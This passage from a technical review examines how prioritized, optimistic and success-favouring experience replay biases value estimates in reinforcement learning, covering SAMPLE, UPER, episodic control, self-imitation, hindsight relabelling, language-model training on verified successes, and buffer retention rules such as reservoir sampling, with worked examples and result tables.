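Their correction, called SAMPLE, keeps the first factor and replaces the second. The agent draws a transition by priority as usual, but uses it only to pick the state and action. It then trains on a transition drawn uniformly from all those in the buffer with the same state and action. If prioritized replay would have devoted 90% of its updates to the bet, SAMPLE still does so, but wins make up the same share of those updates as they do of the bet's transitions in the buffer. The importance-sampling weights apply to the state and action as a whole, so they don't change these proportions at any correction strength.

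They tested SAMPLE in three small environments, with α at 0.6 and b rising from 0.4 toward 1. They scored each agent by its average reward in regular evaluations throughout training, so both slow learning and poor final play lowered the score. In OutlierBandit, which offers the bet and the safe option worth 2, prioritized replay scored 1.59, while SAMPLE and uniform replay both scored 1.97. All three agents chose the safe option by the end.

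In TwoChains, a safe path gives a reward of 1 after eleven steps, while a risky path gives 80 after two steps with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Prioritized replay scored 0.84, slightly above the risky path's average reward of 0.80, and the other two methods scored 0.94.

In FrozenLake, the rare outcome is a loss instead of a gain. The agent crosses an icy grid to reach a goal worth 100 points and loses 300 if it falls into a hole. Each move has a 1% chance of going sideways. Over-sampling the rare falls makes actions beside a hole look more dangerous than they are. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof calculate that, without correction, the target for one such action would be about 50 points too low. Late in training, the prioritized agent reached the goal 62% of the time, compared with 87% for SAMPLE and 86% for uniform replay.

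Larger problems have too many states for exact matches. For MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, a separately trained network compressed each screen into a short code, and the agent treated screens with the same code as the same state. During training, the researchers replaced each positive reward r with r − 30 in 2% of cases and with r + 0.61 in the rest. This left the average reward unchanged but added rare, large losses. They evaluated the agents on the original games.

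| Game | Uniform replay | Prioritized replay | SAMPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| Freeway | 49.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 26.7 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 73.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

The noise caused most of the drop in prioritized replay's scores. In Freeway, prioritized replay scored 49.8 without the noise but only 1.8 with the rare losses. SAMPLE recovered most or all of the lost score in four games. The exception was Breakout, where prioritized replay did about as well as SAMPLE and had a higher final score. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof leave the reason open.

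The table may overstate the problem, because the researchers chose each method's learning rate on the original games and did not adjust it for the noisy ones. For prioritized replay in Asterix and Freeway, the chosen rate was also the lowest they had tried, so a lower one might have done better.

The correction strength, b, also matters. Tests in the three small environments covered both methods at 16 fixed combinations of α and b. With α at 0.6, prioritized replay scored 1.00 in OutlierBandit at b = 0, 1.02 at 0.4, 1.71 at 0.7 and 1.98 at 1. This fits well with the earlier calculation, in which the agent switched to the safe option at about 0.7. SAMPLE scored about 1.97 at all four values of b. Full correction also closed the gap between the methods in TwoChains. The FrozenLake results varied too much to be conclusive, and SAMPLE had the lower average score there with α = 1 and full correction.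 The noisy MinAtar games were not run with full correction throughout, so it is unclear how much of the Freeway collapse ordinary tuning would have prevented.

Full correction has a drawback, at least in principle, because it also cancels the extra emphasis on actions whose values the agent has yet to learn. SAMPLE is meant to keep that emphasis, but it did not clearly beat uniform replay in any of the noisy games, and in Freeway it did clearly worse. The experiments provide good evidence that choosing outcomes by surprise is harmful, but much weaker evidence that choosing actions by surprise is worthwhile.

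### Priorities that discount noise

The main reply from defenders of prioritized replay is that the TD error was always a crude measure, and that a better one would ignore surprises that the agent can't learn from. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (UPER) sets the priority to

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{\text{reducible uncertainty}}{\text{irreducible noise}}\right)$$

More learning could remove reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty, while irreducible, or aleatoric, noise would remain even if the agent knew the odds exactly. The formula estimates how much the agent would learn from one more observation. Suppose an agent is equally unsure of the average reward of two actions, with a reducible uncertainty of 1 for each. If one has a noise variance of 1 and the other has the bet's variance of 99, their priorities are 0.35 and 0.005. The agent replays the less noisy action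 far more often, because it can learn little about an average from a single noisy reward.

The Atari agent estimates the two quantities with ten prediction heads, each of which learns the whole range of possible returns. The spread of their averaged prediction measures the noise. The reducible part combines the disagreement among the heads with the squared distance between their average and the target.

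In one test, five actions had the same average reward but increasing amounts of noise. Agents that prioritized by TD error kept replaying the noisiest action and neglected the most stable one. UPER ended with more accurate estimates, about as good as those of an agent with access to its true errors. Another test used a grid world with random rewards near the start and one large, certain reward at the end. Prioritizing by TD error over-sampled the random rewards but still beat uniform replay, and UPER did better than both.

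On 57 Atari games, UPER had a higher median score than standard prioritized replay. It also beat an otherwise identical ten-headed agent that prioritized by TD error, so the extra heads alone don't explain the gain. The comparison used only three runs per game, and UPER did worse in a few games, including Breakout and Krull.

These results show that it helps to discount noise when choosing which actions to replay, but the formula suggests that UPER doesn't solve the problem with the bet. Suppose the ten heads agree and have learned the bet's true mean of 1 and variance of 99. A win is still 99 away from the mean. UPER counts the square of that distance as reducible uncertainty, so the win's priority is ½ log(1 + 99²/99), or 2.3. A loss is only 1 away, so its priority is 0.005. UPER no longer gives a noisy action extra replay merely for being noisy, but it makes the win's priority about 460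 times the loss's, compared with 99 times under plain TD error. The five-action test could not have revealed this stronger preference for wins, because its buffer held one reward per action and the noise was symmetric.

UPER changes only the priority, so full-strength importance-sampling weights would still remove the bias. An agent could also combine UPER with SAMPLE. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof describe the two approaches as complementary, with the agent using noise-aware priorities to choose the action and uniform sampling to choose the outcome.

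Panahi and colleagues propose a different priority that treats all outcomes of an action alike. Their method, expected PER, trains a second estimator to predict the average TD error for each state and action, and uses that prediction as the priority. For the bet, wins and losses would have the same priority, which would fall to zero once the value estimate was correct. When they added lopsided noise to the chain's final reward, expected PER held up better than Naive PER, though not as well as the full algorithm with importance-sampling weights.

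Expected PER also performed more steadily than uniform replay in Cliffworld, where falling off a cliff brings a large penalty. But it generally did worse than uniform replay at prediction with neural networks, and it performed about as well in the other control problems. Panahi and colleagues conclude that noise does not explain why uniform replay is so hard to outperform.

### When uneven replay helps at all

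Prioritized replay has long performed poorly in robot control, where many agents use two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value. In *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay*, Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022) argue that a large TD error is a good reason to train the critic on a transition but a bad reason to train the actor on it. The actor improves by following the critic's estimates, and a large TD error suggests that the critic is wrong about that transition or the next one. They therefore recommend training the actor mainly on transitions with small errors. Their proof assumes that correct values leave no TD error, which is true only when outcomes don't depend on chance. In the bet, for example, a perfectly correct critic still has errors of 99 and −1.

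*When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader answer based on replay volume, the number of stored transitions that the agent replays for each new step it takes. The sampling rule matters more when this volume is low, because it then determines which transitions the agent learns from at all. At high volume, the agent revisits everything many times, so the order hardly matters. For example, an agent that draws at random and replays each transition once on average never replays about 37% of them. With eight replays on average, it misses only about 0.03%.

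Korniak and colleagues tested this with a rule that favours recent transitions. When the buffer holds its full million transitions, each one is twice as likely to be selected as the one stored 100,000 places before it. They varied the replay volume on 13 simulated humanoid tasks by changing the number of updates per step and the number of transitions per update. At high volume the rule made almost no difference, but its advantage over uniform replay grew as the volume fell.

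How gradually a rule favours recent data also matters. In one comparison of three rules that drew equally recent transitions on average, the smoothest did best and the most concentrated did worse than uniform replay.

Low replay volume is common when many simulations run in parallel and produce data faster than the agent can learn from it. On 29 humanoid tasks of this kind, agents learned up to 1.35 times as fast with the recency rule as with uniform replay, while prioritized replay was about level with uniform replay. When one agent learned 20 tasks at once, prioritized replay gave a modest gain but took considerably more computing time. All of these tasks involve continuous control, and the results may not carry over to Atari. It is suggestive, though, that the original Atari agents replayed only eight transitions per step, compared with 512 for an agent that makes two updates of 256 transitions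 at every step.

Uneven replay can also help when a fixed buffer contains very little of something important. In *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores*, Saxena and Scheinker (2026) score each transition by how unusual its state is compared with the rest of the buffer, without using the reward. Their first test was a grid world with a main room and an annex. Only 5% of the 40,000 stored transitions came from the annex and the corridor leading to it. A small network reached the goal from these areas 88.2% of the time after training with uniform replay and 88.8% with prioritized replay. When three-quarters of each batch came from the most unusual tenth of the buffer, success rose to 98.9%. An agent that was told which transitions were rare, and drew half of each batch from them, reached 98.7%.

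This gain came with less accurate value estimates in the main room, where the network's typical error rose from 0.31 to 0.87. The agent still reached the goal from there, but a network this small could not devote more of its capacity to one region without losing accuracy in another.

Saxena and Scheinker found that full importance-sampling correction removed all the benefit of prioritization, because it cancelled a useful preference for neglected places, so they left it out. The same correction had fixed the agent's failure in OutlierBandit, where the preference was among the outcomes of one action and was harmful. An agent can safely omit the correction only if, as in Saxena and Scheinker's method, its priority score doesn't depend on outcomes.

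Such a score works only if it captures what makes an experience rare. In a second test, a simulated arm pushed a disk to a goal, and in 35 of 985 recorded episodes it had to go around an obstacle. No single position or joint angle distinguished those episodes. Scoring transitions one at a time gave success rates of 38% to 51% on the rare task, compared with 49% for uniform replay and 51% for prioritized replay. When Saxena and Scheinker instead scored stretches of 24 transitions by the disk's position relative to the goal, success rose to 69%.

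## Replay and training that favour high reward

Prioritized replay favours surprising outcomes, whether good or bad. Other methods deliberately favour good outcomes, so their main risk is overestimation. Several of these still learn much faster than competing methods, mostly on tasks with rare rewards and little randomness.

### A separate pool for rewarded transitions

In *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay (2015) trained a Q-learning agent on games in which the player reads descriptions of places and types commands such as "eat apple". They divided the agent's memory into two pools, one for transitions with a positive reward and one for transitions with zero or negative reward. The agent drew a quarter of each training batch from the positive-reward pool, however small that pool was.

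In Home World, a house with four rooms, this agent learned the best policy about 50 training rounds sooner than with uniform replay. Because moves there always have the same result, replaying the end of a successful quest more often helped the agent learn that ending's value sooner without changing it.

The larger Fantasy World has a bridge from which the player has a 5% chance of falling. Narasimhan and colleagues used the two pools there too, but compared them with uniform replay only in Home World. If the last step across the bridge succeeds 95% of the time and rewarded transitions make up 1% of the memory, each success is about 33 times as likely to be replayed as each fall, and falls make up only 0.16% of the replayed attempts at that step. The agent had no importance-sampling weights to correct this.

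### Keeping the best return

Episodic control takes the preference further. In the version that Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, tested, the agent keeps a table with one number for each state and action, the highest return it has ever had after taking that action there. After each episode it applies the rule

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\{Q(s,a),\, R\}$$

where R is the new return. It then picks the action with the highest number. In an unfamiliar state, it averages the numbers from the most similar states in memory. A single good episode is enough to change its behaviour, while a neural network would need many small updates. Exponential reward weighting approaches the same rule as its temperature falls to zero.

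Suppose an action leads to a junction where going left pays 10 and going right pays 0, and the agent has tried each once. The action is worth 10, because the agent can go left from now on. The maximum return is therefore correct, and the average of 5 is too low because it includes a mistake the agent need not repeat. If a coin flip decides which way the agent goes, the returns are still 10 and 0, but the action is worth only 5, half the maximum.

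The maximum return is the right value to store when returns differ because of the agent's later choices, but not when they differ because of luck. In a deterministic task, where luck plays no part, the stored value can't exceed what the agent could achieve again, and it becomes exact once the agent has tried the best continuation.

In a random task, more experience makes the estimate worse. For the bet that pays 100 with probability 0.01, the stored value after n plays is on average 100(1 − 0.99ⁿ). This is about 3 after three plays, 63 after a hundred and 99 after five hundred, when the true value is 1. An agent that mostly follows its table would take a while to go wrong, because it would probably lose its first few plays. Blundell and colleagues' agents chose at random 0.5% of the time. With two options, such an agent would try the bet about once in 400 choices and win about once in 40,000.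 After its first win, it would permanently prefer the bet to the safe option, because the stored value can't fall.

Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that their rule would be strongly risk-seeking in random environments. They tried storing each new return without taking the maximum, but this did worse in preliminary experiments. Their tests used environments with deterministic moves and rewards. On all five Atari games they tried, episodic control learned faster at first than three neural-network agents, including one with prioritized replay. Some of those agents later overtook it on two games.

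Brea (2017), in *Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?*, tested the effect of randomness by comparing episodic control with prioritized sweeping. Prioritized sweeping counts where each action has led and uses the counts to update values backward from important discoveries. The two methods performed identically on deterministic decision trees, where Brea proves they are equivalent. When each action could lead to either of two states at random, episodic control started well but soon settled on poor choices. Prioritized sweeping did clearly better because its counts average over the possible results.

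How much randomness can the rule tolerate? Hu, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizable Episodic Memory for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound for their own version, which replaces the table with neural networks. Let μ be the largest gap between the luckiest possible return from an action and its true value. In the tabular form of their method, the agent's policy falls short of the best one by at most

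$$\frac{2\mu}{1-\gamma}$$

Without randomness, μ is 0 and the policy is optimal. But with γ = 0.99, a gap of only 0.1 allows a loss of 20. The gap for the bet is 99, so the bound is almost uninformative, although the actual loss is only 1 per choice.

Taking the maximum of noisy estimates can also cause overestimation in a deterministic task, because the agent tends to pick an estimate that happens to be too high. Hu and colleagues reduce this error by having one network choose the continuation that looks best and another estimate its value. Without such safeguards, overestimation was severe and performance fell, especially for a simulated humanoid that has to stay upright.

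Averaging returns is the more direct remedy for luck. In *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls*, Le, George and colleagues (2021) move a stored value part of the way toward each new return, so a bad result can lower it. They tested this on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, with random noise added to the rewards. The stored value of the starting state converged to the true value, while the maximum rule overestimated it. An agent using the maximum rule learned quickly but never solved the noisy task. Le and colleagues' full agent solved it within 10,000 steps, but it also had a slower-learning value network, and their memory performed badly without one.

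They kept some optimism. When their agent looked up a value, it sometimes took the highest value among similar memories instead of the average. The best mixture used the average about 70% of the time, so a little optimism at retrieval seems to have helped even when the stored values were fair.

### Self-imitation and rare rewards

In self-imitation learning, the agent trains on its past actions only when they turned out better than it now expects. Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, add this to an actor-critic agent with policy π and value estimate V. For a stored state s, action a and return R, the two extra losses are

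$$-\log \pi(a\mid s)\,(R - V(s))_+ \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\big((R - V(s))_+\big)^2$$

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The first loss makes a successful action more likely, and the second raises the value estimate toward the return. The more a memory's return exceeds the estimate, the more often the agent replays it.

On their own, these updates would push the value estimate up to the highest return in memory, as in episodic control, but ordinary updates from fresh experience pull it down. Oh and colleagues justify the method by arguing that a return the agent has already achieved is a lower bound on the best it could achieve. For a single return, this holds only in a deterministic environment.

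The bet shows how lucky outcomes affect the policy. Suppose the agent usually takes the safe option, so its value estimate is 2, but occasionally tries the bet. An ordinary update pushes an action's probability up or down in proportion to R − V. For the bet, the average push is 0.01 × 98 − 0.99 × 2 = −1, so the agent learns to avoid it. Self-imitation drops the second term, which leaves a push of +0.98. On Atari, Oh and colleagues made four self-imitation updates for every ordinary one. With that ratio and updates of equal weight, the agent would begin to favour the bet even if it sampled its memories uniformly.

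The experiments tested a different problem, in which good outcomes were repeatable but hard to find. In one grid world, the agent had to pick up a key, open a door and collect a treasure. The ordinary agent spent a long time stuck on a policy that only opened the door. With self-imitation, the agent learned to open the door reliably soon after doing so by chance. Exploiting this early success improved its exploration by giving it many more opportunities to find the treasure.

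Adding two apples with small rewards near the start had the opposite effect, and many agents learned to collect the apples and nothing else. Only an agent that combined self-imitation with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states consistently learned to collect everything.

Across 49 Atari games, self-imitation raised the median score from 96% to 139% of the human level and improved on the ordinary agent in 35 games. On Venture, the agent never received a positive reward in training, so it had nothing to imitate and scored zero. On James Bond and Star Gunner, it learned quickly and then stopped improving. Oh and colleagues found that fewer or weaker self-imitation updates late in training fixed this.

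They also tested whether the benefit depends on rewards being rare. On six simulated robot tasks with frequent rewards, self-imitation improved a standard algorithm on three. When the researchers delivered the accumulated rewards only every 20 steps, the algorithm did worse with and without self-imitation, but the advantage of self-imitation grew. This is good evidence that favouring successes can make up for a weak learning signal, at least when the successes are repeatable.

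However, choosing good memories was not enough by itself. Another agent used the same priorities but a different update, which weighted each memory by how much more or less likely the current policy was than the old one to take the same action. Its median score was 47%, lower than that of the agent with no replay. Oh and colleagues suspect that the weights kept it from learning from good actions that its current policy rarely took.

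### Relabelling failures as successes

In many robot tasks, the agent gets a reward only if it reaches a particular goal, and at first it almost never does. Hindsight experience replay (HER) turns these failures into successes. If a robot tried to push a block to one place and the block ended up in another, the agent replays the attempt as though the second place had been the goal. The agent typically keeps the original goal in one out of every five or nine replays, and otherwise substitutes a goal it reached later in the same episode.

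Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that hindsight experience replay (HER) can overestimate risky actions. Their counterexample adds to a task an action that sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. If there are 100 places, the action reaches any given goal 1% of the time. But HER can relabel the place where the agent lands as the goal, so the relabelled attempts always succeed. If one replay in five keeps the original goal, the success rate in the replayed data is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 1, or about 80%. In their experiments, HER learned to choose the freezing action every time.

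The error arises because the agent chooses the new goal after it has seen the outcome. Among replays labelled with goal g, outcomes that led to g are over-represented. Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, derive the exact factor, which in simplified notation is

$$\frac{P(s' \mid s, a, g)}{P(s' \mid s, a)} = \frac{P(g \mid s')}{P(g \mid s, a)}$$

The numerator on the right-hand side is the probability that HER picks g as the substitute goal once the agent has reached s'. The denominator is the same probability before the action's outcome is known. For a random jump that lands on the goal, the ratio is 1/0.01, so HER over-represents that outcome a hundredfold.

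In a deterministic environment, the state and action determine s', so the two probabilities are equal and the factor is 1. A relabelled transition is then what would have happened if the agent had taken the same action while pursuing the new goal. HER changes only how often the agent practises each combination of state, action and goal. Blier and Ollivier prove that in this case its average update is a correct Q-learning step, provided the agent can reach every target state from any starting state.

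Lanka and Wu (2018) had earlier given a different explanation in *ARCHER*, arguing that HER is biased because the policy might not choose the same action if it were really pursuing the new goal. To correct this, they made the rewards for relabelled experiences larger than those for real ones, which sped up learning on two simulated robot-arm tasks. But Q-learning can estimate the value of an action that the policy would rarely choose, and Blier and Ollivier proved that relabelling alone doesn't bias Q-learning in a deterministic task. In a random task, larger hindsight rewards would probably make the overestimate worse.

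Blier and Ollivier also tested an agent that moves around a space with noise in every direction. In six dimensions, ordinary Q-learning almost never reached a goal and failed to learn, while HER succeeded. Blier and Ollivier's own unbiased methods did well in the task with the freezing action, but they gave noisier estimates and failed to learn to push an object with a robot arm, which HER could do.

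### Correcting hindsight replay

USHER, the method that Schramm and colleagues propose, keeps HER's relabelling and corrects it with importance-sampling weights. Weights alone would not be enough, because the relabelled replays of a random jump contain no failures. USHER therefore also replays some attempts with goals drawn at random. If a share α of these replays has random goals, the weight in the same simplified notation is

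$$W = \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{\alpha\, P(g \mid s, a) + (1-\alpha)\, P(g \mid s')}$$

With 100 places and α = 0.01, jumps that land on the goal (successes) make up 99.01% of the replays, and jumps that miss (failures) make up 0.99%. Each success gets a weight of about 0.0101, and each failure gets a weight of 100. After weighting, successes count for 0.9901 × 0.0101, or 1% of the total, which is the correct rate.

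In practice the agent has to learn these probabilities, and a few very large weights would make training unstable. Schramm and colleagues therefore clip the weights, and found that a narrow range of about 0.77 to 1.3 performed best. Clipping removes part of the correction, so the proof that USHER is unbiased doesn't fully apply to the clipped version.

USHER still avoided HER's most obvious mistakes. In a grid world with a short route past a dangerous square and a longer, safe route, HER took the short route and USHER took the safe one. In a driving task, HER ran a red light while USHER waited. A simulated robot that threw a ball in unpredictable wind hit its target 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. A simulated wheeled robot whose shortcut was sometimes blocked succeeded nearly 100% of the time with USHER and about 50% with HER. The physical version reached 6 goals out of 10 with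 USHER and 4 with HER, but there were too few trials to tell the methods apart.

On standard robot-arm tasks, where moves are deterministic, USHER learned about as well as HER. The correction therefore doesn't seem to slow learning much where it isn't needed, though it requires about 2.5 times as many neural-network evaluations per update.

### Training language models on their successes

Language models now learn to reason partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the better-than-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. Most systems use each attempt for one update and then discard it.

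In *RLEP* (2025), the model answers each problem many times after a first round of training, and the system keeps the attempts that reach a verified correct answer. In a second round, every update combines new attempts, both correct and incorrect, with a random selection of the stored successes.

For a fixed maths problem, the same answer always gets the same mark, so a stored success would earn that mark again, while a win on the bet might not be repeated. Replaying the success can teach the model a method that works, although a faulty argument can also reach the right answer by luck. *ExGRPO* (2025) cites several studies in which replaying successes sped up training and improved reasoning, but adds that few researchers have examined which stored attempts are worth using. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that a complete stored solution may no longer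 fit the way the model works after further training. Its method reuses past experience only at critical decisions within a solution.

The case for replaying successes is strongest on hard problems. If every attempt fails, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time and makes eight attempts will fail all eight about 92% of the time. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes ARPO, a system that brings back past successes on a task only when all current attempts have failed. This limits the preference for success to cases where the model would otherwise learn nothing.

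### What happens to diversity

Training only on successes can improve a model's accuracy while making its answers less varied. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and they succeed on 60% and 30% of problems. Each round, it trains on its correct answers until it uses each method as often as that method appears among them. The ratio of the stronger method to the weaker doubles each round, from 1:1 to 8:1 after three rounds, and accuracy rises from 45% to about 57%. But on a problem that only the weaker method can solve, the chance of trying that method at least once in four attempts falls from 94% to 38%.

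Researchers usually track this narrowing through entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens (words or parts of words). When entropy collapses, the model gives nearly the same answer every time. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training only on tokens with an advantage of zero or more, meaning those from attempts at least as good as average, caused the most severe collapse of all the methods tested. In the same study, training only on tokens with an advantage of zero or less kept entropy high.

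*UloRL* (2025) traces the loss of variety to a narrower cause, the repeated reinforcement of tokens the model has already mastered. Entropy rose in all three models tested when training left out tokens in correct answers that the model already gave a probability above 0.99, whereas it fell under ordinary training. Models may therefore be able to keep learning from successes without losing as much variety.

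Avoiding positive rewards doesn't guarantee variety, however. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) gave every sample, good or bad, a reward of −1 and predicted that entropy would still fall on average, because random changes tend to reduce entropy even when they have no overall direction. For example, a model that uses two methods equally often has an entropy of 1 bit. If chance moves it to 60:40 in either direction, its entropy falls to 0.97 bits, although the average over both directions is still 50:50. The experiment showed the sharp, infrequent drops that the theory predicted. Penalizing everything is very different from penalizing below-average attempts, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it suggests that success-only training is not the sole cause of collapse.

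Stored successes can even help preserve variety. *DyJR* (2026) keeps a buffer of recent correct solutions and discourages the model from making them much less likely, without directly rewarding it for repeating them. If the model begins to concentrate on one approach, the buffer can keep it from losing other approaches that recently worked.

### What failures add

Failures contain information that successes lack, especially when they are nearly right. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that, during a critical phase of training, each extra negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an extra positive one. Plausible but wrong answers were much more useful than other mistakes. Models trained with negative examples were much better at telling correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

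That ability is related to, but distinct from, calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model could rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still be far too confident in all of them. To test calibration, researchers would have to compare confidence with actual accuracy in models trained with and without failures. There is good reason to expect a difference, because if a model learned to predict its own accuracy from a store of verified successes, the prediction that best fitted those examples would be 100%.

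## What is kept when memory is full

An agent that records every attempt can still end up with a memory full of successes if it discards the least rewarding item whenever it needs room for a new one. A common way to do this is with a priority queue, a list that the program sorts by some score and cuts off at a fixed length. The queue permanently removes low-scoring items, whereas prioritized replay only samples low-scoring transitions less often.

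Suppose a queue with room for 900 plays of the bet (100 with probability 0.01, otherwise nothing) keeps those with the largest returns, so wins displace losses. After 10,000 plays, the queue holds about 100 wins and 800 losses, so wins make up 11% of memory instead of 1%. After about 90,000 plays, wins fill the queue, and an agent that averages its memories will value the bet at 100. The skew grows with experience because wins accumulate in a queue of fixed size. Importance-sampling weights can't correct the skew once the losses are gone.

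### Keeping a random sample

Reservoir sampling avoids this by giving each experience a random score when it arrives and keeping the B experiences with the highest scores. Because the scores don't depend on the experiences, each of the t experiences so far has the same chance, B/t, of being in memory.

An equivalent version needs no scores. Once memory is full, the nth experience enters with probability B/n and replaces a stored item chosen at random. Any particular stored item therefore has a probability of (B/n) × (1/B) = 1/n of being the one replaced, and survives with probability (n − 1)/n. For an experience that arrived at step i, after memory had filled, the chance of still being there at step t is

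$$\frac{B}{i} \times \frac{i}{i+1} \times \frac{i+1}{i+2} \times \dots \times \frac{t-1}{t} = \frac{B}{t}$$

Everything cancels except B and t, so an experience's arrival time doesn't affect its chance of being in memory. An early experience is more likely to be stored at first, but there are more later experiences that could replace it. With 900 places and 50,000 experiences, each one has a 1.8% chance of being in memory.

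A reservoir therefore avoids the covariance between weight and outcome that shifts an estimate. It can still miss rare events by chance. If 50 of the 50,000 experiences were crashes of an unusual kind, the chance that memory holds none of them is 0.982⁵⁰, or about 40%.

### Four rules for a driving agent

In *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, Isele and Cosgun compared reservoir sampling with three other rules. They wanted to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it trains on new tasks. In a traffic simulator, their agent learned five tasks in sequence: a right turn, a left turn, a left turn across two lanes, a straight crossing and a crossing of six lanes. The agent chose when to wait and when to go, and succeeded if it got through without a collision before time ran out.

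Each task supplied 10,000 experiences. An ordinary buffer that holds 1,000 experiences keeps only the latest tenth of one task, and an agent with this buffer forgot the earlier tasks. An agent with unlimited memory resisted forgetting and did better than networks trained on a single task for the same number of steps.

The selective agents also had 1,000 places, with 900 for a long-term store and 100 for an ordinary buffer of recent experience (Isele, 2018, *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning On Mobile Robots*). Every training batch included 30 transitions from each. The small buffer matters because long-term stores take in new experience slowly. By the end of training, a reservoir of 900 would hold only about 18 of the latest 1,000 experiences. An agent that trained from the long-term store alone did acceptably, but not as well as one that used both.

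The four rules differ only in the score they use to rank experiences in the long-term store. The surprise rule uses the size of the TD error, $\lvert r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\rvert$. The reward rule uses the size of the return, $\lvert R\rvert$. The reservoir rule uses a random draw from a normal distribution. The coverage rule uses $-\lvert N\rvert$, where N is the set of stored experiences within a fixed distance of the item, so it discards items in crowded regions first.

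Agents with the surprise and reward rules forgot earlier tasks. Agents with the reservoir and coverage rules did not, and their success rates came close to those of the agent with unlimited memory. The reservoir was slightly ahead of coverage and more stable. Isele also counted how many of the 900 places each task occupied at the end of training:

| Rule | Right | Left | Left across two lanes | Straight | Six lanes |
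|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 4 | 70 | 345 | 97 | 384 |
| Reward | 117 | 156 | 210 | 154 | 265 |
| Coverage | 221 | 163 | 109 | 106 | 300 |
| Reservoir | 117 | 156 | 229 | 150 | 247 |

### Why surprise and reward led to forgetting

The surprise rule kept almost nothing from the right turn. Isele attributes this to early transitions having smaller errors, so that later ones with larger errors replaced them, and to harder tasks producing larger errors. A TD error depends on the network's estimates when it is computed, so scores from different stages of training aren't really comparable. Rescoring the stored transitions as the network learned made the problem worse, because errors on old tasks shrank and eventually the store held only transitions from the current task.

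Another reason, according to Isele and Cosgun, is that a surprising experience shows what the network has not yet learned, so it is useful for learning but may be a poor record of existing skills. Storing the least surprising experiences didn't work well either.

The reward rule is more puzzling, because it kept nearly the same mix of tasks as the reservoir, yet the agent still forgot. The problem must be which moments it kept from each task. Isele and Cosgun attribute the forgetting to the agent storing only rewarding experiences and so losing the information it needed for credit assignment, which is working out which earlier actions led to a reward. In the column of three states, this would be like remembering the exit but forgetting the moves that lead to it.

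However, this rule doesn't favour good outcomes, because it ignores the sign of the return. The agent received 1 for getting through and −1 for a crash, and lost 0.01 for every step. Without discounting, the return from the start of a 50-step trial is about 0.5 if it ends in success and −1.5 if it ends in a crash. The step penalties make the return larger in magnitude for a crash and smaller for a success, so the rule tends to keep crashes. The driving experiment therefore provides little evidence of what happens when an agent remembers mainly its successes.

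A second experiment comes closer to testing retention by reward. In a grid world with four rooms, the agent received 10 for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 per step for at most 100 steps. Successes therefore scored at least 9 and failures no lower than −1, so ranking by size was nearly the same as ranking by reward. The agent again did poorly on earlier tasks, and the reservoir worked best. This is reasonable evidence against filling a long-term store by reward, although it concerns lost skills and doesn't show that the agent overestimated anything.

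### When coverage works better

A reservoir gives each task space in proportion to the time the agent spent on it. To see when this is a disadvantage, Isele and Cosgun trained the agent on 2,000 experiences of the right turn followed by 25,000 of the six-lane crossing. A reservoir of 900 experiences would hold about 67 right turns on average. The coverage rule kept more of them, and the agent remained better at right turns than it did with a reservoir, while doing about as well on the six-lane crossing. Coverage is therefore the better choice when a task is important but makes up little of the training.

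But coverage can also distort values. In the driving task, Isele measured the distance between experiences using state, action, next state and reward together, so a rare outcome of a familiar action counted as an uncrowded region. In the bet, this rule would keep discarding whichever outcome was more common in memory. Once the agent had seen 450 wins, the memory would settle at half wins and half losses, averaging 50. Measuring distance by state and action alone would avoid this, because the outcome would no longer affect which experiences are kept.

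An agent can also save space by merging memories instead of deleting them. In *Map-based experience replay* (Hafez, Immisch and colleagues, 2023), the agent merges similar states into single nodes and records how often each node followed another. To replay a memory, it picks a node at random, then picks the next node with probability proportional to those counts. This spreads replay across states while roughly preserving how often each one led to another. The method cut memory use by 40–80% on four simulated robot tasks, with small losses in performance. But merging can produce transitions that could never happen in the environment.

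### Surprise-based storage in language models

Keeping the most surprising examples has done better in some experiments on language models. In *SuRe*, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) trained the T5 model on 15 language tasks in sequence, with 1,000 examples of each and room to store 300. They measured surprise by the average negative log-likelihood per token, which shows how improbable the model found the text. After the last task, average accuracy was 72.1% with the most surprising examples in memory and 69.1% with a reservoir. On an easier benchmark of four tasks, the scores were 77.2% and 76.9%.

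The comparison isn't quite equal, because SuRe is told when each task begins and ends and gives every task the same number of places in memory, which is 20 each by the end. The reservoir had no such quotas, so Hazard and colleagues also tested random selection with the same quotas, adding examples to memory after each task.

| How the 300 stored examples were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random, without quotas | 71.0% |
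| At random, with equal quotas | 73.4% |
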